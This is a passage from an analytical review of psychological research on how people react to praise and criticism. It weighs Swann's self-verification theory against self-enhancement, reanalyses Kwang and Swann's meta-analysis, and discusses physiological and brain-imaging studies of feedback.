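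Behaviour towards the evaluator is harder to explain as inference. In another of Swann and Read's studies, people who saw themselves as likable or dislikable met someone they suspected of liking or disliking them. Those who thought themselves dislikable but suspected that the other person liked them made the worst impression. A person can infer that someone has misjudged her, but that inference gives her no reason to correct the mistake by making herself less liked. Swann's explanation is that these people wanted the other person to see them as they saw themselves. They might instead have behaved stiffly because they were uneasy about being liked by mistake. The study is therefore good evidence that something beyond inference is involved, but weaker evidence of what it is.

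A test on judgments alone would need an evaluator whom participants already trusted. If the woman were 90% sure beforehand that he was competent, his praise should raise her estimate that she is skilled from 20% to 61% and lower her confidence in him only to 82%. If she rejected the praise, or lost much more confidence in him than that, she would be resisting it more than her beliefs justify. The 1987 experiment can't show whether people do this, because the students rated the evaluator's competence only after reading his note.

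### Why praise would please someone who doubts it

Inference may explain why the awkward woman doesn't believe the compliment, but not why she enjoys it. Swann's account attributes her pleasure to a system that reacts to threats, and it isn't obvious why such a system would respond to a stranger's opinion of a speech. A more specific explanation is that praise feels good because it usually signals benefits, above all acceptance. People who think well of someone tend to include her and help her, which benefits her whether or not they are right about her. An observer who wrongly believes that the woman is at ease with strangers may still invite her to lunch.

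On this explanation, feelings and judgments can follow different rules even if the mind has only one system. Asking someone how a remark makes her feel is partly asking what will happen to her, while asking whether it is accurate is asking whether it is true. She can therefore feel good about a remark and judge it false without contradicting herself.

Kwang and Swann also suggest that people seek confirmation of a negative self-view only when doing so doesn't put them at risk of being abandoned, since losing the relationship would mean losing the confirmation too. They left one study out of their final analysis partly because its researchers had combined criticism with rejection. Outside the laboratory, too, people often hear criticism from someone who is losing interest in them. Some of the pain that psychologists attribute to unfavourable feedback may therefore be fear of rejection.

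If feelings follow benefits, some praise should be unwelcome. Kwang and Swann argue that people avoid evaluators who think far too well of them, because such evaluators may later be disappointed and leave. The awkward woman might therefore dread a compliment from a manager who is about to put her in charge of entertaining clients. The same criticism should also hurt less from a husband who clearly won't leave than from a new boyfriend. We would expect neither exception if feelings depended only on whether feedback was favourable. There is also a little evidence from the brain. *Sincere praise and flattery* reports more activity in a reward region after sincere praise than after flattery, although both are favourable.

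In the 1987 experiment, students felt better after praise than after criticism even though the evaluator had nothing to offer them. This counts against the idea that people work out the benefits of each compliment as they hear it. But the pleasure could be a habit, learned over many years in which kind words tended to come before kind treatment. People may then enjoy praise without asking what this particular speaker will do. This version of the benefits account is hard to distinguish from Swann's fast affective system, and may be better seen as an explanation of how people develop that system.

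### Do there have to be two systems?

Two-system theories have drawn heavy criticism since 1987. In *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), the psychologists David Melnikoff and John Bargh objected that these theories group together properties that often occur separately, such as being fast, effortless, unintentional and unconscious. A practised typist, for example, types with little effort but intentionally. If they are right, a researcher can't conclude that a response is emotional because it is quick, or reasoned because it is slow.

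This criticism weakens Swann's original account, which treats feelings as fast and crude and judgments as slow and precise. Some of the evidence about feedback also fits that account badly. Brown and Marshall's results on shame after failure suggest that at least some feelings depend on what people believe about themselves. And a shy man who hears that he is the life of every party can reject the description without deliberating.

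The criticism is less damaging to the prediction that Swann and his team tested in 1990, which requires only that people can tell whether a remark is pleasant more easily than they can tell whether it fits how they see themselves. A single process that registered a remark's tone first and then checked it against memory would lead hurried people to choose praise, just as two systems would. Swann and colleagues conceded in 1987 that the line between the systems was not clear-cut, but defended it as a useful way of thinking about the results.

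An experiment could test the stronger claim by repeating the 1987 procedure with some students rehearsing a phone number as they read the note and answered the questions. Swann's account predicts that rehearsing the number would make students' accuracy ratings depend less on whether the note matched their self-view, but would not change the effect of praise on their mood. If mood instead depended on what students could expect from the evaluator, those not rehearsing a number should be more pleased by praise from someone they were about to work with than by praise from someone they would never meet. Distracted students should enjoy both about equally.

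## Does the split hold across the other studies?

The split between feelings and judgments needs explaining only if it is general, and most of the evidence so far comes from one experiment with about a hundred students. In 2010 Kwang and Swann pooled the studies from which they could calculate both the valence effect and the match effect. Their results support Shrauger well on feelings, less well on judgments, and least on judgments of whether the feedback is accurate, which seem closest to belief.

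### Pooling the studies

Kwang and Swann searched five databases and the reference lists of earlier reviews, and asked mailing lists and prominent researchers for work they might have missed. Kwang read all the abstracts and then any article that looked promising. They included a study only if its researchers had measured participants' self-views and could supply enough figures to calculate both effects. They excluded twenty-six studies of judgments and four of feelings for lack of figures.

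They converted each effect into a correlation and averaged the correlations, weighting each study by its number of participants. Judgments included how accurate people found the feedback, how much attention they paid to it, and whether they credited a result to themselves or to circumstances. Feelings included mood, anxiety, satisfaction and liking for the evaluator.

The researchers averaged the results twice, first across every usable study and then without those they considered unfair tests of the two theories. This cut the studies of judgments from 45 to 38 and the studies of feelings from 28 to 25.

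| Reaction | Studies | Valence effect | Match effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 38 | .18 | .30 |
| Feelings | 25 | .29 | .13 |

Shrauger described this pattern. The tendencies are modest, since a correlation of .30 corresponds to about 9% of the variation in people's answers. Kwang and Swann also pooled studies of how people choose feedback and of close relationships, and neither motive was always stronger in those studies.

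### Inside the averages

Kwang and Swann also averaged the results for each kind of question separately. The next table orders the kinds of question from those whose answers depend most on praise to those whose answers depend most on fit with the self-view. Two of the studies of feelings appear in two rows.

| Question | Type | Studies | Valence effect | Match effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the feedback | Feeling | 3 | .62 | .03 |
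| Positive feelings only | Feeling | 2 | .39 | −.03 |
| Emotions in general | Feeling | 7 | .31 | .05 |
| Enjoyment of the task | Feeling | 3 | .16 | .09 |
| Negative feelings only | Feeling | 6 | .12 | .09 |
| Liking for the evaluator | Feeling | 6 | .34 | .35 |
| Accuracy of the feedback | Judgment | 15 | .31 | .33 |
| Recall of the feedback | Judgment | 1 | .45 | .50 |
| Causes of success and failure | Judgment | 20 | .14 | .27 |
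| Attention to the feedback | Judgment | 1 | .00 | .28 |
| Claiming better results than one got | Judgment | 1 | −.11 | .50 |

For judgments of accuracy, the two effects are almost the same size, so people with negative self-views should on average find praise and criticism about equally accurate, while confident people find praise more accurate. The usual summary, that judgments follow the self-view, is therefore too strong here, even though students with negative self-views in the 1987 experiment found the critical note clearly more accurate.

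The advantage of the match effect comes mostly from questions about causes, which account for about two-thirds of the participants in the studies of judgments. A student who fails a test may blame her ability or bad luck, and students with negative self-views are more likely to blame themselves. That judgment fits Shrauger's proposal, but it isn't a judgment about whether someone else's description of the student is true. Some of these researchers were studying how schoolchildren or depressed patients explain success and failure, not how people judge a stranger's evaluation of their speech.

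The valence and match effects are also equal for liking the evaluator, which Kwang and Swann count as a feeling. This equality depends on a single study of romantic attraction, by Katz and Beach, with 198 participants and a match effect of .87. The other five studies average .27 for valence and .23 for the match. Swann and colleagues had already called liking a hybrid of feeling and judgment, which is a reason to check the results without it. In the remaining 19 studies of feelings, the valence effect is .27 and the match effect only .06, so the feeling half of the split is clearer than in the headline figures.

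### A study that moves the accuracy average

The accuracy average also depends heavily on which studies are included. Swann and Read's 1981 study of 74 people has a match effect of .84 and a valence effect of zero. Without it, the average valence effect would be slightly larger than the average match effect, at .33 to .30. Leaving out the largest study instead would make the match effect much larger than the valence effect, at .39 to .27.

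That largest study, with 236 students, is *Reactions to Positive and Negative Feedback* (Stake, 1982). Students estimated their potential for college and career-related work as a percentile and took three tests that supposedly measured it. They then received an invented result 12 to 15 percentile points above or below their own estimate.

Both results were equally far from what the student had said about herself, so neither matched her self-description. A match effect could arise only through a separate questionnaire on how capable students felt in general. The study is therefore a poor test of self-verification, but an unusually good test of whether people find praise easier to believe than an unfavorable result equally far from their self-view.

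In Stake's study, students rated the test's accuracy at 5.06 on a seven-point scale after the good result and 3.90 after the bad one. The 1987 experiment couldn't settle this because its two groups were not equally far from neutral. Stake's design avoids that problem. Modesty might still explain the result if students privately thought better of themselves than they had written, because the higher score would then have been the closer match.

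The students' later estimates of their own potential count against that explanation. On average, they raised their estimates by 8.3 points after the good result and lowered them by 7.4 after the bad one, a difference in size too small to be reliable. In both cases the estimates moved about halfway towards the result. The students still rated the test as less accurate when the result was bad, so accuracy ratings evidently reflect something besides belief.

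### Feelings and judgments in the same people

Like Shrauger's review, the meta-analysis mostly compares studies of feelings with different studies of judgments in its main averages, but its lists also allow a better comparison. Eight of the studies that met its final rules, including the 1987 experiment and Stake's, appear under both judgments and feelings. Each has the same number of participants in both lists, for a total of 885.

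In these eight studies, weighted by size, the valence effect is .28 for judgments and .35 for feelings. The match effect is .24 for judgments and zero for feelings, and in all eight studies the match affected judgments more than feelings. This is the best evidence in the meta-analysis for a split, but the split is one-sided, because the self-view influences judgments and hardly affects feelings, while praise influences both by similar amounts.

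The average match effect of zero on feelings is probably too low. Six of the eight effects are listed as exactly .00, and real measurements are seldom exactly zero. Kwang and Swann probably entered zero when researchers reported a nonsignificant effect without giving a figure. Stake, for example, reported only that the effect on mood was not significant. The 1987 experiment is also listed as .00, although its group averages show a small match effect on mood. If the true value in all six cases were .10, the average match effect on feelings would be .07.

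The same habit could exaggerate the split throughout the meta-analysis. Among the 28 studies of feelings, eight match effects are exactly zero, compared with one valence effect. Among the 45 studies of judgments, eight valence effects are exactly zero, compared with two match effects. Replacing the zeros with .10 would narrow both gaps but not close them, raising the final match effect on feelings from .13 to .16 and the final valence effect on judgments from .18 to .21.

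### How firm the averages are

Kwang and Swann report very large *t* statistics for the differences between the two effects, 17.4 for judgments and 39.1 for feelings. This statistic is the difference divided by its standard error, and researchers usually want it to be about 2 or more.

These numbers are too large because the calculation treats participants, not studies, as the independent observations. For judgments, the difference between the two effects averaged .067 across all 45 studies, with a standard deviation of .27 between studies. Computing the standard error by dividing that deviation by the square root of 4,885, the number of participants, almost exactly reproduces the published result. But each study contributes only one difference, and the average is uncertain because the studies disagree. Testing more people in each study would do little to reduce that disagreement, so the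 calculation should use the square root of 45 instead.

With 45 studies, *t* falls from 17.4 to about 1.7, which is too low to rule out chance. The result depends on how much weight large studies get. If every study counts equally, *t* is about 2.5, and for the 38 studies in the final set it is about 3.0. The match effect is probably the larger one for judgments, but the evidence is of ordinary strength. For feelings, the same correction leaves *t* at about 3.0 with Kwang and Swann's weighting and 3.8 with equal weights, so the evidence for that half of the split is stronger.

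The correction also explains why their test for accuracy favours valence (*t* = 8.9) although their final averages lean slightly towards the match (.33 against .31). The test includes 1,832 participants, the total for all 19 studies of accuracy before they removed any, when the averages were .27 for valence and .20 for the match. The test therefore compares the earlier averages, and their choice of which studies to remove reversed the order.

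The exclusions matter because Swann, whose theory was under test, helped to choose them, and he and Kwang did so after calculating the first set of averages. Some of the seven exclusions from the studies of judgments are hard to dispute. One team had given people praise but no criticism, and another had altered people's mood instead of giving them feedback. Others are debatable. Anseel and Lievens had asked 389 people how useful some feedback was for improving themselves, and Kwang and Swann excluded the study because they decided that usefulness differs from accuracy. Restoring that study alone would lower the accuracy average for valence from .31 to .27 and the one for the match from .33 to .23.

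The exclusions didn't all help Swann's theory. Three of the seven excluded studies had a larger match effect than valence effect, three had the reverse, and one showed no difference. The three that favoured self-enhancement were much bigger, though, with 615 participants against 193. Kwang and Swann kept Stake's study, which hurt their case more than any other and which they could reasonably have excluded. They also published the figures for every study they removed, so sceptical readers can add them back to the analysis.

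The results also differ by who ran the experiments. Swann was an author of five of the 15 studies in the final accuracy average, and those five average .50 for the match and .25 for valence. The other ten average .25 for the match and .34 for valence, or .31 and .29 without Stake's. Swann's team may have run better tests, since they took care to match the feedback to the self-view and, at least in 1987, recruited people from the extremes. They may also have been more likely to write up results that favoured the theory. The published figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

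Results on questions about causes are safer in this respect, because Swann was not an author of any of the 20 studies. Most of the researchers weren't trying to test self-verification, so they had less reason to leave contrary results unpublished. The match effect is also larger than the valence effect in 14 of the studies, smaller in five and equal in one.

Kwang and Swann report no test for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print significant results and leave others unpublished. They did ask researchers for articles they had missed, but small studies often fail to detect a match effect, and teams that looked for one without success may never have published. The newest studies in their lists date from 2009, so their averages exclude any later replications.

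### Studies that seemed to contradict Shrauger

The two teams that tested Shrauger's proposal before 1987 both reported results that seemed to go against it. In 1981 McFarlin and Blascovich measured judgment by asking people how good they were at a task and how well they expected to do at it. They measured feeling by asking what future performance people would prefer. According to Swann and colleagues, the preferences correlated .62 with one of the judgments, almost as closely as the two judgments correlated with each other (.67). If feelings and judgments were largely independent, the preferences should have correlated only weakly with the judgments.

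Swann and colleagues replied that a preference about the future isn't an emotional reaction to feedback, which seems right. A person can be miserable about a bad result and still hope for a good one next time. The experiment's judgment results still fit Shrauger's proposal. Kwang and Swann list it with a match effect of .41 and no valence effect, and Crocker and Park (2004) cite it as evidence that people with high self-esteem are more confident than those with low self-esteem, especially after an initial failure. Kwang and Swann excluded it because the researchers measured self-views about social skill but set a spatial task.

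Moreland and Sweeney's 1984 study is harder to explain away. They asked students about their feelings and judgments after a midterm exam. Both followed self-enhancement, and students with low self-esteem generally thought good results described them better than bad ones did. Kwang and Swann list the match effect as −.09 for accuracy and −.03 for causes, so the judgments did not show the predicted pattern.

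Swann and colleagues blamed the median split that Moreland and Sweeney had used to divide the students. Most students think fairly well of themselves, so the lower half would have included many with positive self-views. When these students rejected a bad result, they were being consistent with those views.

The reply can account for part of the finding. Suppose 70 students in every 100 have positive self-views. The lower half then contains the 30 with negative self-views and 20 with positive ones. If *V* is the valence effect and *M* is the match effect, the lower half will prefer praise by 0.6 × (*V* − *M*) + 0.4 × (*V* + *M*) = *V* − 0.2*M*. That can easily be above zero even if the 30 students with negative self-views believe criticism more than praise. But the upper half will still prefer praise by *V* + *M*, so splitting at the median would shrink the measured match effect to 60% of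 its true size.

Moreland and Sweeney statistically controlled for how well students expected to do, which explains the rest better. If a negative self-view makes a bad result believable by leading the student to expect one, then controlling for expectations removes most of the self-view's effect. Kwang and Swann gave this as their reason for excluding the study from the judgments. Expectations do seem to matter. In *The Effects of Self-Esteem and Expectancies for Success on Affective Reactions* (1992), a study of 132 university students, how students explained a result was related to whether it had confirmed what they expected.

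Kwang and Swann were inconsistent here, because they kept the same study in the averages for feelings, where its valence effect of .63 and match effect of −.06 widen the split. If the statistical procedure was a problem for one comparison, it should have been a problem for the other. Removing the study would make little difference, though. The average valence effect for feelings would fall from .29 to .27, and the average match effect would rise from .13 to .14.

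The anagram experiment described earlier gives the clearest support for Shrauger outside Swann's own work. In *Self-Consistency, self-enhancement, and accuracy in reactions to feedback*, people with low self-esteem found bad results more accurate than good ones and took more responsibility for them, while people with high self-esteem did the reverse. Both groups felt better after good results. Kwang and Swann counted the experiment only under causes, so their accuracy average leaves out its accuracy ratings.

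The experiment also measured something that neither theory covers well. When people later rated their own ability and predicted their future performance, both their earlier self-esteem and the result they had just received affected their answers. The researchers treated this as a third influence, a concern for accuracy. This partial updating resembles the ordinary inference described earlier and the way Stake's students moved halfway towards their scores.

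### A continuum instead of a split

Five years before the 1987 experiment, Stake had objected to dividing reactions into two kinds. Stake argued that they lie on a continuum, with mood and satisfaction, which depend on feeling, at one end and responses such as recall, which depend on reasoning, at the other. On this view, ratings of accuracy and explanations of success and failure fall in between, because they mix what people want to believe with what they already think of themselves.

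Kwang and Swann's averages fit this description rather well. Liking for the evaluator and the judged accuracy of the feedback are next to each other in the table, with nearly identical figures, whereas a clean split would leave a gap between feelings and judgments. Judgments about causes are closer to the reasoning end than Stake supposed, and the figure for recall comes from only 22 people.

A continuum is compatible with two processes. If one process responds to praise and another compares feedback with the self-view, each answer may draw on both in different proportions, and the answers will spread out along a line. Swann and colleagues already accepted this for liking. But the continuum does undermine the assumption that a researcher can tell which process an answer reflects by whether the question sounds emotional or intellectual. For example, in Stake's second experiment, with 190 students,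 those told they had done well on a symbol-copying test later rated doing well on it as more important than those told they had done badly (5.29 against 4.84 on a seven-point scale). That rating is a judgment, but only the valence of the feedback affected it.

The continuum can fit any results if researchers use those results to decide where each question belongs on it. Stake's findings also don't quite support the proposed order. The students' revised estimates of their potential should lie at the reasoning end, where self-consistency theory is supposed to hold, but students with low self-esteem revised theirs no differently from the others. Differences between people with high and low self-esteem appeared only in the middle of the continuum.

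Stake offers one principle, borrowed from a 1973 review by the psychologist S. C. Jones, that could predict which side of the split a question will fall on. People are less inclined to flatter themselves when their answer has consequences for how they will have to perform later. A student who raises her estimate of her own potential sets a standard she may fail to meet, so she has a reason to be careful. Calling a test accurate, or saying that doing well on it mattered, commits her to very little, so her pleasure at the result can more easily affect her answer.

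## Are feelings indifferent to whether feedback fits the self-view?

In Kwang and Swann's pooled studies, feelings hardly depended on whether feedback fitted the self-view, with an average effect of .13. Ayduk, Gyurak and colleagues (2013), in *Consistency Over Flattery*, describe the meta-analytic effect as not significantly different from zero, which makes it seem slightly weaker than the average of .13 does. They suspected that the method explained the result, because earlier researchers had measured feelings only through self-reports.

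They suggest that reports of feelings could mislead in two ways. A student who has just heard praise may think success ought to make people happy, and so say she is happy. Or she may not know what she feels. They think questions about whether feedback is accurate are less affected, since convention doesn't dictate whether someone should agree with an evaluator.

That last step is doubtful, because modesty is a convention too and could lead people to call praise inaccurate. The 1987 experiment also gives some reason to trust reports of mood. The mood gap between praised and criticised students was much smaller among those who answered the judgment questions before reporting their mood. If students had merely been reporting how one ought to feel after praise, the gap should have lasted longer than a few minutes.

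### Measuring feelings without asking

Ayduk and colleagues recruited 82 students at Berkeley and 69 at Harvard for a mock job interview. The students filled in a questionnaire on overall self-esteem and rested for five minutes while attached to a blood-pressure monitor. Each then gave a speech to a man and a woman who were secretly working for the researchers. Thirty seconds in, the interviewers began either smiling and nodding or frowning and shaking their heads. A minute later they interrupted to say, for example, that the student was very clear, or that she could be much clearer and more articulate. They kept the same expressions through five minutes of questions.

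The students rated their mood before the speech and again before the questions. The researchers analysed how much blood pressure rose during the questions. At Berkeley, two people watched silent video of the speeches and rated how negative each student's face and posture looked, without knowing which feedback the student had received. At Harvard, the students finished by making a collage from felt, paper and glitter, and six professional artists judged its creativity.

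The researchers dropped four students, one for very poor English and three who had skipped the self-esteem questionnaire. They lost blood-pressure readings for about a fifth of the students because of faulty sensors and noisy signals. The video and the collages each came from only one campus. The table gives standardised coefficients, which put all four measures on the same scale.

| Measure | Students | Valence | Match with self-esteem |
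|---|---|---|---|
| Negative mood, reported | 147 | −.34 | .01 |
| Rise in blood pressure | 115 | .01 | −.23 |
| Negative expression and posture | 75 | −.36 | −.23 |
| Creativity of the collage | 68 | −.10 | .28 |

A negative number in the first three rows means that praise, or feedback that fitted the student's self-esteem, reduced the reaction. A positive number in the last row means that such feedback improved the collage.

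Reported mood varied only with whether the feedback was positive or negative, much as in 1987, while blood pressure varied only with whether the feedback matched the student's self-view. For a student one standard deviation below average in self-esteem, the coefficients imply that blood pressure rose about half a standard deviation, or roughly 9 or 10 millimetres of mercury, more after praise than after criticism.

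Students' faces and postures depended on both whether the feedback was positive and whether it matched their self-view, but the match had the smaller effect (.23 against .36). Students with low self-esteem therefore still looked slightly less unhappy after praise than after criticism, though the difference was too small to rule out chance. Ayduk and colleagues write that these students responded better to criticism in both their expressions and their blood pressure, but their figures show this only for blood pressure. This matters because facial expression is the experiment's closest measure of feeling that doesn't rely on asking the students.

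### How much the experiment can bear

The three match effects are only modestly significant, with *p* values between .017 and .03. If the true effects were exactly as large as the published ones, each test would reach significance roughly 60 to 70% of the time with samples of this size, and all three would do so only about one time in four. The effects may be real, but they are probably smaller than published.

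The match effect on blood pressure was weaker during the speech itself (−.15, *p* = .11), and it was not reliable at either campus alone. At Berkeley, the match also had no reliable effect on either of two measured substances in the body that increase under stress.

The students with "low" self-esteem didn't think badly of themselves. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average self-esteem score was 5.21 at Berkeley and 4.77 at Harvard, so even a student one standard deviation below average was above the midpoint of 3.5. For most of the low group, the criticism still didn't match how they saw themselves, though the mismatch was smaller than for their classmates.

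Ayduk and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't capture feeling alone. Blood pressure responds to how people appraise a situation as well as to emotion, and a student may smile less at praise because she doesn't believe it. Consistent with this, blood pressure was almost unrelated to reported mood (correlations of .04 at Berkeley and −.11 at Harvard). The students may have misreported their moods, or their blood pressure may have reflected something other than mood.

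Worry about what came next is a plausible explanation. A student who doubts her ability and has just heard that she is doing splendidly may fear disappointing the interviewers during the next five minutes of questions. This resembles Swann's pragmatic reason for avoiding flattery, that other people will act on it. The collages fit this too, since students with low self-esteem made less creative ones after praise than after criticism. Ayduk and colleagues prefer the explanation that people use up mental effort resisting feedback that contradicts their self-views, but the experiment doesn't show which is right.

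People with low self-esteem sometimes report mixed feelings about success. In *Snatching Defeat from the Jaws of Victory*, Wood, Heimpel, Newby-Clark and Ross (2005) found that people with low self-esteem reported more negative emotions after a written exercise about success than people with high self-esteem did.

People with low self-esteem tend to be in a worse mood than people with high self-esteem whatever happens, so a mood gap after success doesn't by itself show that feelings depend on whether feedback fits the self-view. The gap would also have to be wider after success than after failure, and Brown and Marshall found that it was wider after failure.

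### Asking about fit one word at a time

Overall self-esteem is only a rough guide to whether a particular remark fits a person's self-view. Van Schie, Chiu and colleagues measured fit for each remark separately in *When compliments do not hit but critiques do* (2018). They interviewed 46 women, 14 with clinically low self-esteem, and told them that another participant would judge them from the recording. In a brain scanner, each woman then read 45 words supposedly chosen to describe her: 15 positive ("happy"), 15 negative ("arrogant") and 15 in between ("reserved"). She rated her mood from 1 to 4 after each word, and after leaving the scanner she rated how well each word applied to her.

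Reported mood followed both valence and fit. By the published coefficients, mood was about 1.1 points higher after a positive word than after a negative one of middling fit. For the in-between words, mood was about 0.8 points higher when the word applied very much than when it didn't apply at all. For positive words, that difference was about 0.5. So the women's own mood reports showed an effect of fit, without the need for a hidden measure.

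The order of the questions weakens this result. A woman hurt by the word "arrogant" might have decided afterwards that it didn't apply to her, in which case the hurt caused the poor fit.

van Houtum, Will and colleagues (2022), in *Adolescents' affective and neural responses to parental praise and criticism*, removed that problem. They had adolescents rate the words at least a week before the scan, and about seven weeks before on average. In the scanner, the adolescents read words that they believed their mother or father had chosen for them. In the 59 whose data the researchers analysed, mood was again lower after words that didn't apply. Criticism hurt more when it didn't fit, and a poor fit took less away from praise. The researchers had registered these predictions before analysing the data.

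Fit may also explain part of what looks like pleasure in praise. The adolescents' mood was 1.25 standard deviations higher after positive words than after negative ones, but they also thought the positive words fitted them better, by 1.68 standard deviations. Among the in-between words, mood was about .22 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation of fit. If the same held for the positive and negative words, fit would account for about .37 of the 1.25, or 30%.

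Neither study fully separates fit from valence. The researchers sorted the words into three groups, but words within a group differ in how flattering they are, and people differ in what they find flattering. A woman who considers "reserved" a virtue is probably more likely to describe herself that way and happier to be called it. Some of the apparent effect of fit may therefore be an effect of valence that the three groups were too coarse to capture.

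### Why overall self-esteem can hide the effect

These results seem to contradict the coefficient of .01 that Ayduk and colleagues found for reported mood, but two opposing tendencies could cancel out to produce it. Criticism fits the self-views of people with low self-esteem better, which should make it hurt less, but they also seem more vulnerable to criticism in general. Van Schie's participants with lower self-esteem reported a worse mood after negative words, especially words that didn't apply to them, although that last result was barely reliable.

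Van Houtum and colleagues thought the two tendencies might cancel out, so they predicted that adolescents with more and less positive self-views would react similarly to criticism. They found no reliable difference. A researcher who knew only each adolescent's general self-view would have concluded that feelings don't depend on whether feedback fits it.

Cancelling can't be the whole explanation, though. In 1987, Swann and colleagues measured the same trait that their note described, and the match effect on mood was still small. The imaging studies may have detected more because each person reacted to 45 words. The researchers could compare each person's reactions to different words, so differences in general cheerfulness between people didn't obscure the result.

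In *Neural and computational processes underlying dynamic changes in self-esteem*, Will, Rutledge and colleagues (2017) suggest another way for a self-view to affect feelings without producing a match effect. In their model, momentary self-esteem rises when feedback is better than expected and falls when it is worse. Suppose the awkward woman expects a 3 out of 10 from an observer and her confident sister expects a 7. A compliment worth 8 raises the woman's self-esteem by 5 and her sister's by 1. Criticism worth 2 lowers the woman's by 1 and her sister's by 5. Both sisters feel 6 points better after the compliment than after the criticism, so the match effect is zero, even though they react very differently to each remark.

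The model also implies that the awkward woman should feel better than her sister after any given remark. The students in 1987 showed the reverse: the confident ones were in a better mood whichever note they read. But Swann and colleagues did not measure mood before the note, so a lasting difference in cheerfulness could have hidden the effect of surprise.

### What the brain scans add

The scans offer only weak support for separate systems. In van Schie's study, negative words produced more activity than positive ones in regions that often respond to rejection, including the anterior insula. Words that fitted the self-view produced more activity in the precuneus, which other researchers have linked to memories of one's own life. This looks like a division between reacting to a word and checking it against memory, but van Houtum and colleagues, who also found the insula response to criticism,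 found no region that responded to fit in their adolescents. Activity in a region also can't show whether a person was feeling something or reasoning.

### Positivity and consistency in learning

Experiments suggest that the bias towards praise extends beyond reported feelings to people's beliefs about themselves, which depend on whether feedback is favourable as well as whether it fits. In *Learning About the Self* (2022), Elder, Davis and Hughes gave 46 students feedback on traits that form a network, in which some traits imply many others. The students learned from favourable feedback and tended to dismiss unfavourable feedback. They also changed their views least on the traits with the most implications, where a change would have disturbed the rest of their self-view. A follow-up, *A Fluid Self-Concept* (Elder, Davis and Hughes, 2023), models how the brain might use these links to keep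 the self-view both positive and coherent.

Favourable feedback also tends to fit the self-view, so an apparent preference for good news in such findings could equally be a preference for confirmation. García‐Arch, Sabio‐Albert and Fuentemilla (2025), in *Selective Integration of Social Feedback Promotes a Stable and Positively Biased Self‐Concept*, measured this overlap. Participants rated themselves on a list of traits, saw invented ratings from three strangers and then rated themselves again. The researchers counted feedback as fitting when it pushed people further in the direction they already leaned, for example when someone who rated herself as unsociable received an even lower score from the strangers. The odds that feedback fitted were 11 times higher when it was favourable.

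In two further experiments, they gave each participant equal numbers of flattering and unflattering self-judgments, which separated valence from fit. Fit strongly influenced how much people changed their self-views, and valence had a moderate influence. García-Arch, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Positivity Bias*, likewise concluded that alignment with existing self-views drives how people take in feedback. Fit also outweighed valence in Kwang and Swann's averages for judgments.

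### Feeling against judgment, or reports against everything else?

The evidence doesn't support a split between reported feeling and every other response. Ayduk and colleagues' results could be read that way, which would make the split an accident of questionnaires. But reported mood responds to fit when researchers ask about it word by word, and facial expressions, which involve no report, responded more to valence than to fit. Self-views also change more readily after good news. Only blood pressure and the creativity of the collages followed fit alone. Creativity isn't a feeling, and blood pressure was almost unrelated to students' reported moods.

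The older distinction between feeling and judgment is roughly right, but it is one of degree. Feelings depend more on how positive the feedback is, and most judgments depend more on how well it fits the self-view, but each factor has some effect on both. People mind being misdescribed, and they seem to mind it most when the description is unkind.

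## When people choose their feedback, do they follow feeling or judgment?

Someone who rates a compliment on separate scales for mood and accuracy can report that it felt good and that it was inaccurate. But if the awkward woman may hear more from only one of two observers, she must choose between the one she would enjoy and the one she would believe.

On average, the two motives are about equally strong. Kwang and Swann pooled 19 studies of how people seek feedback, with 1,624 participants, and found a valence effect of .22 and a match effect of .25. They report that the match effect is reliably larger (*t* = 4.5), but their test again counts participants instead of studies. Counting studies reduces *t* to about 0.5, so the difference could easily be chance.

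### Choosing feedback and rating it

The averages differ more when we separate the studies by what participants did.

| What participants did | Studies | Participants | Valence effect | Match effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose which evaluator to meet | 5 | 581 | .13 | .17 |
| Chose which feedback to see | 6 | 491 | .11 | .32 |
| Rated how much they wanted the feedback | 8 | 552 | .41 | .27 |

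In their text, Kwang and Swann report a valence effect of .18 when people chose their feedback, but the six studies in their table average .11, and their confidence interval fits only the lower figure. The match effect is larger than either figure.

By these averages, people with negative self-views tend to choose criticism over praise, but give praise the higher rating when asked how much they want to read each. *Self-Verification in Clinical Depression* (Giesler, Josephs and Swann, 1996) found that 82% of depressed participants chose unfavourable feedback over favourable, as did 64% of those who had low self-esteem but weren't depressed. The difference between those two groups could be due to chance.

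Choices and ratings could plausibly differ. A participant can rate both evaluations highly, so the pleasure she expects from the flattering one can raise its rating without lowering the other's. Choosing makes her give one up, which may prompt her to consider which is worth having. She also has to accept the consequences of her choice. In a 1981 study by Swann and Read, participants even spent their own money to get feedback that confirmed their self-views.

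The studies don't establish that choosing makes the difference, however, because different researchers tended to use different methods. Swann was an author of five of the six studies in which people chose feedback, but only three of the eight in which they rated it. The valence effect, which measures how strongly participants preferred praise, averages −.02 in his five choice studies and is zero in his three rating studies. It is .50 in the one choice study by other researchers and averages .48 in their five rating studies. Within each group of studies, then, the preference for praise was almost the same whether participants chose feedback or rated it.

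Some of the gap between research teams may come from recruitment, since Swann's team often selected people from the ends of a self-view scale. Kwang and Swann's sorting of studies is also unreliable. They count a 1989 experiment as a rating study, although its participants chose questions from a list. The rating group also includes a study by Silvera and Seger with a valence effect of .90. Without it, the averages for ratings are nearly the same, at .33 for valence and .28 for the match.

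### Which trait, and which verdict

In ordinary life people can also choose what the feedback is about. That 1989 experiment, the first in *Agreeable Fancy or Disagreeable Truth?*, let students choose both the topic and whether to ask for good or bad news. Swann and colleagues recruited 43 women who scored in the top or bottom third of their class on social confidence, and told them that a computer was analysing their personalities. Each woman rated herself on the five traits from the researchers' earlier survey of 486 undergraduates, and ranked the traits by how much she wanted feedback on them. For each trait, she then picked two of six questions for the computer to answer. Three invited good news ("What is this person's greatest asset at sports and games?") and three invited bad news, such as a question about her largest problem in sport.

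The main analysis covers the 20 women who saw themselves as clearly good at one thing and clearly bad at another. Half of them ranked their best trait first, and only one ranked her worst trait first. Women with low self-esteem also wanted to hear about their best trait more than their worst.

Their choice of questions, by contrast, depended on the trait. The women picked an average of 1.30 favourable and 0.70 unfavourable questions about their best trait, and 0.75 favourable and 1.25 unfavourable questions about their worst. Their overall self-esteem made no difference. Neither preference was quite significant at the usual level (*p* = .055 and .056), but the difference between them was (*p* = .017).

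On these two traits together, the women picked 2.05 favourable questions out of 4, about half, so they showed no overall preference for favourable verdicts. Kwang and Swann list the study's valence effect as zero, which fits the questions but leaves out the ranking. The women did prefer good news, but got it by asking about things they were good at. Asking about real strengths satisfies both motives, because the praise is pleasant and the person believes it.

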